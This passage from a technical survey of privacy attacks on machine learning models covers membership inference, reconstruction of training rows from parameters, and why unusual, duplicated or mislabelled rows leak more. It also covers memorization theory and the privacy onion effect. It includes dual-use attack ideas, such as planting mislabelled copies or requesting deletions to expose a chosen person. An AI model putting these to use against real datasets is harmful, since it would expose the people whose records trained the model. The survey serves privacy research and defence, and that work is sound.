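| TabICL v2 | 0.765 | 0.708 | 0.977 | no limit |
| PrivTab, μ = 1.6 | 0.543 | 0.533 | 0.554 | 0.871 |
| PrivTab, μ = 0.4 | 0.515 | 0.514 | 0.526 | 0.611 |
| PrivTab, μ = 0.05 | 0.501 | 0.504 | 0.513 | 0.514 |

With TabICL, the attack's AUC was 0.977 or more on about 50 of the 1,014 rows. On the most exposed row, its accuracy approached 100% for both ordinary models. These results come from small contexts, and a single row could matter less in a table of 100,000.

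PrivTab's limit also covers someone who obtains the summary and the network's parameters, so it still holds under white-box access. The protection reduces accuracy somewhat. Across 33 datasets, PrivTab's AUC for predicting labels was on average 0.009 below that of ordinary logistic regression at μ = 1.6, 0.026 below at μ = 0.4 and 0.122 below at μ = 0.05. The limit assumes that each person has only one row.

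Pretraining on simulated tables avoids a further leak, which can occur when a developer pretrains a model on real data and then adapts it to another task. *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data*, by Abascal, Wu and colleagues, showed that pretraining rows could be detected by querying only the adapted model, even when its answers no longer included the rows' original labels. Adapting the model with differential privacy did not prevent this, because the guarantee covered only the rows used for the adaptation.

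### Networks as weighted sums of rows

An ordinary neural network doesn't store its training rows, but theory suggests that some networks come close to the SVM formula. The theory covers networks in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies every output by a power of that constant. If such a network classifies every training row correctly and training continues with very small steps, its parameters approach, up to an overall scale,

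θ = Σ λᵢ gᵢ.

Here gᵢ is the gradient of row i's margin, the amount by which the score for the correct class exceeds the next highest score. The weight λᵢ is zero except for the rows with the smallest margins, which serve as support vectors.

*ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a membership attack. The attacker has the parameters and a pool of candidate rows that includes the training data. The attack assigns each candidate a weight so that the weighted sum of the candidates' gradients matches the parameters as closely as possible. A large weight suggests that the candidate was in the training data. The table shows the TPR at an FPR of 0.01% for networks trained on 25,000 images from the CINIC-10 dataset.

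| | Attacker knows the training settings, data source and share of members | Attacker knows none of these |
|---|---|---|
| LiRA (black-box) | 7.6% | 2.3% |
| ImpMIA (white-box) | 3.7% | 5.3% |

LiRA needs reference models that resemble the target, so it works less well when the attacker has to guess how the developer trained the target. ImpMIA trains no reference models. Its apparent improvement may come from the larger pool of candidates in the second test. The two attacks had almost the same AUC in that test, 0.87 and 0.88, so using the parameters helped only at very low false positive rates.

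### Reconstructing whole rows

The same equation can yield rows that the attacker has never seen. In 2022, Haim and colleagues treated the inputs as unknown too, and searched for images and weights that together reproduce a network's parameters. Golbari and colleagues report that this search recovered dozens of nearly pixel-perfect training images from two-class classifiers.

Reconstructing training images from a model's parameters is harder than testing membership, roughly because there are more unknowns to solve for. Each parameter supplies one equation. A small colour image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values, so 500 images and their weights give about 1.5 million unknowns, which a network with a few million parameters could in principle determine. For 25,000 images there are about 77 million unknowns, but ResNet-18, the network Golbari and colleagues attacked, has about 11 million parameters.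 Testing 80,000 known candidates involves only 80,000 unknowns, one weight per candidate.

In the attacks of Balle and colleagues described earlier, only one row is unknown. Those attacks and Haim's therefore work under very different conditions:

| Attack | What the attacker needs besides the parameters | Models | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balle and colleagues, by solving equations | every other row | linear and logistic regression and similar models | the missing row, exactly |
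| Balle and colleagues, with a second network | every other row, the training procedure and the initial parameters | image classifiers | an approximation of the missing image |
| Haim and colleagues | no training rows | small networks that fit all their training data | some of the training images |

Later work has relaxed some of Haim's conditions. Buzaglo and colleagues extended the method to more than two classes in 2023, and Oz and colleagues applied it in 2024 to models built on top of a pretrained network. According to Golbari and colleagues, all these attacks remain limited to training sets of at most a few thousand examples and mostly to simple networks. The attacks are evidence that parameters can contain whole rows, but they don't show that an outsider could recover patients' records from a large model trained on millions of them. Balle and colleagues found that differential privacy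 could prevent reconstruction by their own attack with very little loss of accuracy.

### Telling a reconstruction from an invention

A reconstruction method that has learned what handwritten digits look like can produce a convincing digit even if the model's parameters contain no trace of the missing training image. A realistic reconstruction is therefore weak evidence of leakage. Balle and colleagues checked their reconstructions against the true images, which an outsider doesn't have.

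A developer can compare each result with the training rows and with an equal number of fresh rows from the same population. If the results depend only on the population, about half should be closest to a training row. If 40 out of 50 independent results are, chance is a very unlikely explanation, since it would produce 40 or more only about once in 80,000 trials. To show that a particular row leaked, the developer can rerun the attack on models trained without it. If the same image still appears, it came from the other rows or from the attacker's general knowledge.

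An outside attacker has fewer ways to check whether a reconstructed image was in the training data. The retraining check described earlier works only if training is deterministic and the attacker knows all the other rows. Otherwise, the attacker might run a membership test on the image, but this can mislead because the search selects images that fit the model. The image may therefore have an unusually low loss even if it was not in the training data, and a false positive rate measured on ordinary images no longer applies.

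A reconstruction can also be partly right. A recovered patient record might have the correct age and hospital, while the search filled in the most common diagnosis for such patients. Each value then needs its own comparison with imputation, as in attribute inference.

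## Why unusual and badly predicted rows leak more

Some rows in a dataset can be far more exposed than others, as the test of TabICL on clinical records showed. Dorseuil and colleagues explain such differences for linear regression, where a row's exposure depends on how unusual its inputs are and how badly the true pattern predicts its outcome.

### Population leverage and structural error

Take one fixed row with inputs x and outcome y, and draw the other n − 1 rows at random from a population. The p inputs are normally distributed with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Each outcome is xᵀθ*, the true pattern, plus normal noise with variance σ². The fixed row's population leverage L and structural error u are

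L = xᵀΣ⁻¹x and u = y − xᵀθ*.

L is the row's squared distance from the centre of the population, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for correlations between inputs. With a single input, a patient three standard deviations from the mean has L = 9. The population average of L is p, the number of inputs, so a model with ten inputs has an average L of 10. The structural error is the part of the outcome that even the true pattern does not explain. For example, a patient may need far more of a drug than their age, weight and genes suggest.

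Unlike the leverage used earlier, neither quantity depends on the other rows in the dataset. That leverage, written h below, always lies between 0 and 1.

### From the identity to the gap

The derivation starts from the identity for the four-row regression, by which including a row multiplies the error on it by 1 − h. Squaring gives

loss with the row = (1 − h)² × loss without the row,

so the gap between the two losses is

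loss without − loss with = (2h − h²) × loss without.

When the other rows are random, h equals L/(V + L), where V has a chi-squared distribution with n − p degrees of freedom. In a large dataset V is close to n − p, which makes h about L/(n − p) and h² negligible. The loss without the row averages u² + σ²L/V. The second term arises because the model has to estimate the true pattern from limited data, and it also becomes negligible as the dataset grows. To first order, this leaves

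average gap ≈ 2u²L / (n − p).

The table applies the formula with n − p = 1,000 and σ² = 1.

| Row | L | u² | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 10 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Unusual inputs | 50 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Badly predicted | 10 | 9 | 0.18 |
| Both | 50 | 9 | 0.90 |

The last row has five times the typical leverage and nine times the typical squared error, so its gap is 45 times the typical gap. Including the terms that the approximation drops would lower the last row's gap from 0.90 to about 0.84 and barely change the typical gap of 0.02.

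A row must be both unusual and badly predicted to leak much. A row with L = 50 that lies exactly on the true pattern has a gap of only about 0.005, because a model trained without it already predicts it almost perfectly. A badly predicted row whose inputs are close to the population average has L close to zero, so it has almost no effect on the fitted model.

The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n because each row has less influence when there are more rows. The most exposed row in the table would have a gap of 0.09 with n − p = 10,000 and 0.02 with n − p = 45,000. That gap would still be 45 times as large as the typical row's gap in the same dataset. *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) similarly reports that attacks on forecasting models recognised a smaller share of records, and of people, when the training data covered more individuals.

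An attacker also has to distinguish the gap from the variation caused by the other rows. Without the row, the model's error on it varies with a standard deviation of about σ√(L/(n − p)). Including the row shifts the error by about uL/(n − p), so the average errors with and without it are

(|u|/σ) × √(L/(n − p))

standard deviations apart. This is 0.1 for the typical row and 0.67 for the most exposed one, which gives AUCs of about 0.53 and 0.68. At an FPR of 1%, the best attack on the loss would recognise the typical row 1.2% of the time and the most exposed row 3.8% of the time. A simple regression on a thousand rows can therefore hide even quite unusual people from an attacker who doesn't know the other rows. The distance shrinks only with the square root of n, however, so it takes 100 times as much data to reduce it to a tenth.

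### Why training loss is a poor guide

A data holder who checks only the rows the trained model predicts worst can miss exposed rows, because high leverage makes a row more exposed but lowers its training loss. The two rows with u² = 9 in the table would have training losses of about 8.8 and 8.2, and the row with the lower loss has a gap five times as large.

The four-row regression is a more extreme case. The last row moves the slope five times as far as a row with x = 1 and the same initial error, but ranking by training loss would put the last row far below that row.

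### Extending the score to neural networks

Most neural networks end in a linear layer, which turns features computed by the earlier layers into the final scores. Dorseuil and colleagues treat these features as the row's inputs, hold the earlier layers fixed, and estimate the loss gap from a single trained model.

In linear regression, the exact gap is e²(2h − h²)/(1 − h)², where h is the row's leverage and e is the error that remains after training. Other models generally have no exact formula, so the researchers use two approximations. The first is the influence function, which becomes 2e²h in linear regression. The second takes one step of Newton's method, a standard optimisation technique, towards the model trained without the row, and becomes 2e²h/(1 − h). For a two-class classifier that gives a row the probability p̂, the factor 2e² becomes (y − p̂)²/(p̂(1 − p̂)), and h is a weighted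 version of leverage.

The four-row regression shows why the extra division by 1 − h matters:

| Loss gap | Last row (x = 5) | Row with x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 98.9 | 7.0 |
| Influence function | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| Newton step | 19.1 | 6.9 |

The Newton step and the influence function are both accurate for the ordinary row but far too low for the last one. The Newton step still ranks the two rows correctly, while the influence function reverses their order.

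### How well the score finds exposed rows

Dorseuil and colleagues tested the scores against each row's measured vulnerability to LiRA. For each combination of dataset and model, they trained 200 reference models on random halves of the data and recorded how often LiRA classified each row correctly. They then calculated the scores on 16 other models and checked how many of the 1% of rows most vulnerable to LiRA were among the 5% with the highest scores. Choosing 5% of rows at random would find, on average, 5% of those most vulnerable rows.

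The table compares the Newton score with the training loss and the gradient norm, which measures how much a row contributes to the parameter update in one training step. The last two columns give the rank correlation with LiRA's success over all rows, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Data and model | Found by loss | Found by gradient norm | Found by Newton score | Rank correlation, loss | Rank correlation, Newton |
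|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, small BERT | 28.2% | 5.3% | 28.8% | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Film reviews, BERT with only the last layer trained | 10.7% | 7.2% | 8.2% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| House prices, ridge regression | 12.3% | 12.3% | 13.3% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| House prices, neural network | 52.2% | 22.5% | 74.9% | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 53.7% | 36.8% | 62.8% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
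| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 23.5% | 12.3% | 36.8% | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Blood cell images, DINOv2 with only the last layer trained | 74.3% | 82.3% | 90.4% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Building energy use, neural network | 12.5% | 14.6% | 33.3% | 0.53 | 0.54 |

The Newton score found more of the most exposed rows than the loss did in seven of the eight settings. The influence function gave similar results. Two of the seven improvements are no larger than the variation between models, and the energy dataset has so few rows that its figures are very noisy. That leaves four clear improvements, of 9 to 23 percentage points.

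Ridge regression is the model closest to the theory, but its result was only 13.3%. This may be because most of LiRA's top 1% were there by chance, since the theory also predicts that a simple model trained on thousands of rows will expose hardly any of them. The Newton score's top 0.1% contained 36% of the most exposed 0.1% of rows, compared with 6% for the loss.

The rank correlations are barely better than those of the loss, and for the small BERT model they are worse. The researchers attribute this to the many rows on which LiRA does little better than guessing, because the order of those rows is mostly noise. The score is useful for finding the most exposed rows but not for ranking the rest.

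The researchers also scored rows that were not in the training data, as a data holder might before deciding whether to add them. On CIFAR-10, they found 75% of the most exposed rows using the loss alone, up from 54% for training rows, and 79% using a version of the Newton score. According to the theory, the improvement occurs because training has not yet reduced the error on these rows.

Scoring all the CIFAR-10 rows took about 30 seconds per model, compared with 13 hours to train the reference models. Applying influence functions to the whole network took over two hours per model and found fewer exposed rows, possibly in part because the calculation needed a heavy numerical correction to work at all.

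On ImageNet-100, a larger image dataset, the loss found 22% of the most exposed rows and the Newton score found 18%. Some of these models fitted up to 99% of their training images, and LiRA was right 83% of the time for the average image, so many rows were highly exposed. Leverage ranked the images almost exactly as the loss did, so it added little information. The scores matched LiRA better than they matched RMIA or Shokri's attack, particularly in regression. The scores estimate the effect of removing a row, whereas RMIA compares the row with other rows.

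The formula for the gap assumes normally distributed inputs and a truly linear pattern, and few real tables have both. In a neural network, removing a row would also change the features that the earlier layers compute, and the score does not account for this. The score ranks rows but does not set a limit on what an attacker could learn. On CIFAR-100, 63% of the most exposed images were outside the top 5% of scores, so a low score is not evidence that a row is safe.

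### Duplicates and near-duplicates

Suppose the four-row regression also contains a second copy of its last row. Each copy then has a leverage of 25/53 instead of 25/28. Adding the original when the copy is already there raises the slope only from 3.79 to 3.89, and the loss gap falls from 98.9 to 0.8. Removing both would lower the slope to 2. The copy therefore makes it much harder to tell whether the original was in the training data, but slightly easier to tell whether at least one of the two was.

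*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in image classifiers. The researchers chose 48 CIFAR-10 images and added eight slightly altered versions of each, with the same label, to the training data. For the 24 most exposed images, the attack's success fell from the equivalent of an AUC of 0.78 to 0.56. Exact copies reduced it further. Adding unrelated images from the same class had no measurable effect, so the protection came from the resemblance, not the extra data.

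In a related test, Liu and colleagues varied the number of near-duplicates from 1 to 16. The AUC for detecting the original image fell from about 0.55 to 0.51, while the AUC for detecting that some near-duplicates were present rose from 0.56 to 0.74.

Language models retain more of the exact row than image classifiers do. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on news articles, many of which circulate in slightly different versions. The attack detected training articles with an AUC of 0.87 when the training data contained no other version of them, and 0.75 when it did. A likely reason is that a near-duplicate image already teaches a classifier the right label, whereas a language model has to predict every word and can keep improving on the exact text. To check whether the task caused the difference, the researchers trained GPT-2 on the same news texts and their paraphrases for both tasks.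 The AUC for the exact text was 0.53 when the model learned to classify the texts and 1.00 when it learned to predict the words.

Near-duplicates can also make an attack label a row as a member when it was not in the training data. Liu and colleagues set LiRA's thresholds for an FPR of 1%, using reference models trained without any version of the article. LiRA then labelled as members 99.7% of the articles that were absent from the training data but had a near-duplicate in it. Removing near-duplicates above a similarity threshold and retraining did not solve the problem, because the less similar versions left in the data still caused false positives. A positive result may therefore show only that the developer trained on something very similar, which matters when a publisher offers it as proof that a particular article was used.

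### Several rows from one person

Duplicates protect a row only if they stay in the data when the row is removed. If both copies in the regression belong to the same patient, leaving that patient out removes both, and the patient is slightly more exposed than if they had only one row.

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, therefore measured exposure per patient. They trained 200 models per dataset on random subsets of patients, keeping all of a patient's records either in or out of the training data. They calculated an AUC for each record and gave each patient the highest AUC among their records, since recognising any one of them reveals that the patient was included. A patient with nine ordinary scans and one very unusual scan is as exposed as the unusual scan, and patients with more records have more chances of having such a scan.

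An attacker who holds several of a person's records can also combine the evidence from them. In *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, attacks became more successful as the attacker obtained more of a person's records, but were already strong with only a small fraction of them.

Having several records from one patient also weakens differential privacy when the guarantee covers single records. A guarantee of ε for one record becomes 3ε for a patient with three. With δ = 0 and ε = 1 per record, this raises the highest AUC an attack can reach from 0.73 to 0.95. Knolle and colleagues found that models trained with ε = 1 per record exposed some patients beyond the single-record limit. They conclude that protecting every patient fully requires a guarantee that covers all of a patient's records together.

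### Wrong labels

A mislabelled row usually has a large structural error, because the true pattern predicts a different label. If a model confidently returns the wrong label for that row, it probably learned the label from the row itself. *Why Train More?* (2023) formalizes this with a bound that relates an attacker's advantage on a row to how far the model has memorized its label.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, randomly changed 10% of the training labels in CIFAR-100. The accuracy of the LiRA attack rose from 74.2% to 78.9% and that of the RMIA attack from 75.3% to 80.8%, and accuracy generally rose further with more wrong labels. But two of the other attacks became less accurate, and the share of members that RMIA identified at a false positive rate of 0.1% fell from 9.4% to 7.2%.

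These figures pool all the rows, so they don't show directly how exposed the mislabelled ones were. They do suggest that some correctly labelled rows also became easier to classify. Half of the rows tested were members, so mislabelled members made up only about 5% of the test. Even if RMIA had previously misclassified every one of them, getting them all right would have raised its accuracy by about 5 points, less than the 5.6 it gained.

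A mislabelled row can expose another row. In image experiments by Liu and colleagues, adding mislabelled copies of an image raised the attack's success on the correctly labelled original from the equivalent of an AUC of 0.78 to about 0.90. The copies train the model to predict the wrong label, so it gives the true label a very low probability unless the original is also in the training data. An attacker who can add rows to the training data can use this to expose a chosen person. Adding correctly labelled near-duplicates alongside the mislabelled copies reduced the AUC to about 0.6.

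## Memorization of rare rows, and what happens when they are removed

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argues that on many datasets, a model that learns general patterns and ignores exceptions would be less accurate than one that memorizes some rows. A model memorizes a row if it gives the row's recorded label only because it was trained on that row. Ignoring exceptions to protect unusual rows could therefore make a model less accurate.

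### Why an accurate model may have to memorize

Feldman's argument starts from the claim that data contain many subgroups of very different sizes. Photographs labelled "bird", for example, show many species, some close up, some in foliage and some against the sky. A few of these combinations are common, and many others are rare. Feldman also assumes that a model cannot reliably predict a subgroup's label until the training data include at least one of its members.

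In a dataset of n rows, some subgroups will have only one row. Some of these lone rows come from subgroups that make up roughly 1/n of the population, so similar cases are likely to turn up again. Others come from subgroups so rare that no similar case will ever appear. A training procedure can't distinguish the two kinds from a single row. If it doesn't fit lone rows, the model loses accuracy on the subgroups that recur. To be as accurate as possible, the model has to memorize all the lone rows, including the useless ones.

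A simplified version of one of Feldman's examples shows how much useless memorization this can involve. Suppose half of a population belongs to 5,000 uncommon subgroups, each with one person in 10,000, and the other half belongs to 50 million tiny subgroups, each with one person in 100 million. Every subgroup has its own yes-or-no label, which nobody can guess from the other subgroups. In a dataset of 10,000 people, about 1,840 rows will be the only one from an uncommon subgroup, and about 5,000 will be the only one from a tiny subgroup. Memorizing the 1,840 raises accuracy on new people by 9.2 percentage points, while memorizing the 5,000 raises it by 0.0025 points. The learner can't tell which rows are which, so it has to memorize all 6,840 to gain the 9.2 points.

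Feldman proves a general version:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of lone rows the model gets wrong),

where τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Here α is a subgroup's share of the population, and the averages are over the possible shares. A subgroup with share α appears exactly once with a probability proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ is the average share of a subgroup that appears exactly once. In the example, τ is 0.27/n. Feldman also calculates τ for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subgroup is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. With 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 rows, τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the rows are the only ones from their subgroup. If there are ten equally common labels, the best learner has an error rate of about 15%, and a learner that doesn't memorize those rows has an error rate about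 7 percentage points higher.

Rare rows alone are not enough for this result. If the 5,000 uncommon subgroups in the example were replaced with 200 larger ones, each containing 25 people in 10,000, the dataset would still have about 5,000 lone rows. But almost all of them would come from tiny subgroups, and ignoring them would barely increase the model's error. The increase depends on how much of the population belongs to subgroups with a share near 1/n.

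The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. If labelling errors are uncommon, the recorded label of the only row in a subgroup is still the best guess, so the most accurate learner fits it even when it is wrong. In a well-represented subgroup, the other rows indicate the right label, and memorizing a wrong one can reduce accuracy.

The theory also depends on fitting a row changing the model's predictions for similar cases in its subgroup. Otherwise fitting the row wouldn't help, because a developer could alter a model's answers on the exact training rows without affecting its accuracy on anyone else. Feldman proves that fitting a row has this effect for certain linear classifiers and argues that neural networks probably behave the same way.

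If the theory is right, any method that limits memorization lowers accuracy, and lowers it more for small groups. Feldman considers a problem with ten labels and 5,000 subgroups that follow a Zipf distribution. Capping every memorization score at 0.5, which corresponds to protecting labels with ε of about 1.8, adds 1.5 percentage points of error when there are 50,000 rows and 3.5 points when there are 10,000. If two groups of people with equally varied data contribute 50,000 and 10,000 rows to the same model, the cap therefore lowers accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller group.

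### Testing the theory on images

Feldman and Zhang tested these predictions with the thousands of models they had trained to estimate memorization scores. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a score of at least 0.3. Training without those images lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. This suggests the memorized images were not just noise, because removing noise should have done less damage than removing random images.

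The theory also predicts that a memorized row helps with a few specific new cases. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of one training image and one test image from the same class. The training image had to have a memorization score of at least 0.25, and including it in training had to raise the probability of a correct answer on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
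|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images affected | 33 (0.33%) | 888 (8.88%) | 1,462 (2.92%) |
| Affected by only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

They then retrained the CIFAR-100 network 100 times without the training images in these pairs, at most 1,015 of the 50,000. Overall test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. Most of these training images therefore seem to help with one or two similar test images and little else.

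Some of this benefit comes from how people assembled the benchmarks. CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates. When a training image raised the chance of classifying a test image correctly by more than 40 percentage points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same set. More than 80% of the effects were smaller, and those pairs mostly showed similar-looking subjects in unrelated photographs. The benefit also depends on the dataset. Hardly any such pairs turned up in MNIST, because its handwritten digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples.

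Removing rows shows that they are useful, but not that a learner has to memorize them to benefit from them. A network trained on the same images but unable to memorize their labels might still learn something from them. The experiment supports the theory but doesn't rule out this possibility.

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) reports a similar result for three language tasks, where removing the most memorized examples lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. The study measured memorization with influence functions, which Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (*SoK*, 2023) consider less reliable than retraining for deep networks. It may therefore have misidentified some of the most memorized examples.

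Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut that used 1/720 as much computing. They trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on random subsets. The shortcut found 38 images with a memorization score above 0.25, while full retraining found 18,099. The earlier layers had already learned from every image, so leaving an image out of the last layer's training removed little of its influence. A developer who checked for memorization this way would miss nearly all the memorized images.

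### Storing the whole row

An accurate model must sometimes memorize more than a row's label. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, prove that for some tasks, it must retain nearly everything in many of the rows that are the only examples of their kind, including details irrelevant to the task.

Suppose a dataset has one row from each of 1,000 subgroups, and each row lists 1,000 yes-or-no attributes. Members of a subgroup share values for 150 attributes, and coin tosses decide the other 850. The task is to identify a new person's subgroup. The new person matches the right row on about 575 attributes and any other row on about 500. That gap is nearly five standard deviations, which is usually enough to pick out the right row from 1,000.

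A single row doesn't show which 150 attributes matter. If the learner saves space by keeping a random 100 attributes from each row, the right row matches on about 57.5 of them and a wrong row on about 50. The gap is now only 1.5 standard deviations, so dozens of wrong rows will match better than the right one. To stay accurate, the model must also keep most of the attributes that are just coin tosses.

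Brown and colleagues ran experiments on artificial data for a task of this kind. Simple attacks with only black-box access to logistic regressions and neural networks recovered on average more than 97% of the values in the lone rows. The proofs concern how much information a model contains and do not guarantee that an attacker can extract it. They also assume that subgroups are independent of one another, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for images or language.

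More rows from the same subgroup reduce the need for this memorization. With two rows, the learner can discard every attribute on which they differ, which removes about half of the coin tosses. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) calculate that, for tasks like this one, each extra row cuts the information a model must retain about the subgroup's rows by a factor of about four. For subgroups whose members have normally distributed numerical values, they find that this information falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n here is the number of rows from that subgroup. Ten rows then require about a tenth as much information in total as one row, or a hundredth as much per row on average. For that problem, they prove that collecting more data is the only way to reduce memorization without losing accuracy.

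### How far the argument reaches

According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear whether the settings in these proofs resemble typical datasets, and memorization can make a model less accurate when many labels are wrong.

Arpit and colleagues raised another objection in 2017. They found that some methods for reducing overfitting made networks worse at fitting random labels without making them much less accurate on real ones, and concluded that learning does not require memorization. Feldman replies that almost all of those networks still fitted their real training labels nearly perfectly, although their accuracy on new data was at most 78%, so they must have memorized many of the real labels.

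The answer also depends on what counts as memorization. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures it by how well a network can predict random labels attached to its training images. On CIFAR-100, this measure did not correlate with Feldman and Zhang's score. The paper attributes this to their score measuring generalisation, since it is high when a model trained without the image gets it wrong. On this view, a network could memorize less by the random-label measure without becoming less accurate. Feldman and Zhang's score is still more relevant to membership inference, because it measures how much leaving an image out of training changes the model's accuracy on that image.

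*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* suggests that a model may also benefit from memorization by combining rare features it memorized from separate examples. If so, a rare row could help with cases outside its own subgroup.

None of these objections shows that a developer can avoid memorizing lone rows without losing accuracy. But the theory concerns the highest achievable accuracy, and a developer can choose to accept slightly less.

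### The privacy onion effect

One way to try to reduce exposure is to remove the most exposed rows and train again. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested this on CIFAR-10 by training 200,000 models on random halves of the 50,000 training images. They used the LiRA attack to measure how often an attacker could tell whether each image was in the training data. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed images, most of them atypical and some mislabelled, and repeated the procedure on the remaining 45,000. The models' accuracy fell by at most two percentage points.

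| Images attacked | TPR at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|
| All 50,000, before the removal | 1.5% |
| The 45,000 that would remain, before the removal | 0.1% |
| The same 45,000, after the removal and retraining | 0.6% |

Going by the first two figures, the attack had identified about 14% of the 5,000 most exposed images. Removing them should have cut the overall rate by a factor of 15, but it fell only by a factor of 2.5. The remaining images became about six times as exposed. Carlini and colleagues call this the onion effect, because removing one layer of exposed rows uncovers another. They also saw it on CIFAR-100.

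They tested four other explanations on CIFAR-10:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance errors in the exposure scores made them remove the wrong images | Score every image twice, with separate sets of 100,000 models | The scores had a correlation of 0.9998, and 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images were the same |
| Each image matters more in a smaller dataset | Remove 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 least exposed | The attack succeeded almost exactly as often as on the full dataset |
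| Duplicates had been hiding some images | Remove 5,275 duplicates before starting | The effect remained |
| The network has limited room for memorizing, and the removal freed some of it | Add 5,000 CIFAR-100 images with random labels in place of the removed ones | The 45,000 images stayed about as exposed as without the additions |

The images added in the last test were extreme outliers that the network would have had to memorize. If the network's limited capacity for memorization had been the cause, these images should have protected the others as much as the original outliers did.

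Removing the images 100 at a time and recalculating the scores after each step didn't help either. Carlini and colleagues got almost the same final result.

The remaining explanation is that ordinary rows become outliers when more extreme rows nearby are removed. To test it, Carlini and colleagues chose target images and, for each one, removed the 25 training images whose absence made it easiest to detect. The table shows the attack's average advantage for ten targets of each type.

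| Target images | Before | After removing 25 chosen images |
|---|---|---|
| Those whose exposure rose most in the main experiment, excluding duplicates | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Random images | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Images that were almost safe at first | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Removing all 5,000 images had raised the advantage on the first group to 0.80, so removing 25 well-chosen images produced more than half of that increase. The effect therefore comes largely from removing similar images. This also explains why the CIFAR-100 images offered no protection, since they did not resemble the images at risk. The averages are rough because there were only ten images of each type, and the effect on random images was small.

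Simpler models behave the same way. In the four-row regression, removing the row at x = 5 raises the leverage of each remaining row from 1/28 to 1/3. In the SVM example, removing the sick patient at 8 turns the patient at 15 into a support vector. The long-tail theory suggests a similar mechanism for neural networks. If a subgroup has two rows, each helps the model learn the other's label, and removing one leaves the other as the only row in the subgroup.

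### One person's deletion and another person's risk

A row's exposure therefore depends on which other rows are in the training data. A patient with a rare condition may be fairly safe in a dataset that includes two similar patients, but easy to recognise once those two are removed.

Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR give people a right to have their data deleted in some circumstances, and people who learn that they are highly exposed have the most reason to use it. Deleting their rows and retraining the model protects them, but people with similar rows may become more exposed. Carlini and colleagues also describe an attack in which someone requests deletions chosen to expose a particular person. The attacker would need to control rows that resemble the target's, for example by having contributed them.

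Deletion doesn't always have this effect. Removing random images from CIFAR-10 left the attack about as successful as before, so a typical deletion request probably makes little difference to anyone else's privacy. The risk comes from removing unusual rows that were partly hiding others.

### When rows become exposed during training

Exposure also changes during training. In *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked individual images through 400 epochs, or passes through the training data. They saved their networks every ten epochs and ran LiRA on each saved copy to measure every image's true and false positive rates at that stage.

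On CIFAR-10, exposure rose in a burst. At the peak, about 13% of the images on which the attack had low true and false positive rates moved into the most exposed category between one measurement and the next. In that category, the true positive rate is at least two thirds and the false positive rate is below one third. By epoch 150, the attack's advantage had already changed by unusually large amounts on more than 70% of the images that would be vulnerable at the end. This figure doesn't show how many safe images an early check for such changes would also flag. Each estimate used only 20 reference models, so the rates for single images are coarse and some apparent movements may be noise.

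The images that became exposed were mostly those that were hard for the network to learn. Exposure correlated at about 0.4 to 0.6 with how long the network took to classify an image correctly and consistently. Its correlation with a measure of the model's uncertainty about the image was about 0.5 in a small network and 0.8 in the largest one. The size of an image's gradient had almost no correlation with exposure. A likely explanation for the timing is that the network first learns images that resemble many others, and its predictions on these never depend much on whether they were in the training data. The loss on difficult images stays high until the network fits them individually, which is when their presence in the training data starts to become detectable.

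The training method also affects exposure. Chen and colleagues trained the same network for 160 epochs with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for parameters where small changes barely affect the loss. The share of images moving into the most exposed category peaked at 2.7% with stochastic gradient descent and 0.9% with sharpness-aware minimization, which also had a lower loss. Some of the exposure under ordinary training was therefore avoidable, even if the long-tail theory is right that an accurate model must memorize some rows.

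Chen and colleagues suggest using the early signs to protect difficult rows during training. Dropping those rows would risk the onion effect, because the images that looked safe at epoch 150 did so while the difficult rows were still in the dataset.

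## Average leakage and leakage for the most exposed rows, as measured

Suppose 1% of the rows in a dataset have a per-row AUC of 0.998 and the other 99% have an AUC of 0.5. The average AUC is then 0.505. The average would be the same if every row had an AUC of 0.505, which is only slightly better than guessing, so it can't show whether any row is badly exposed.

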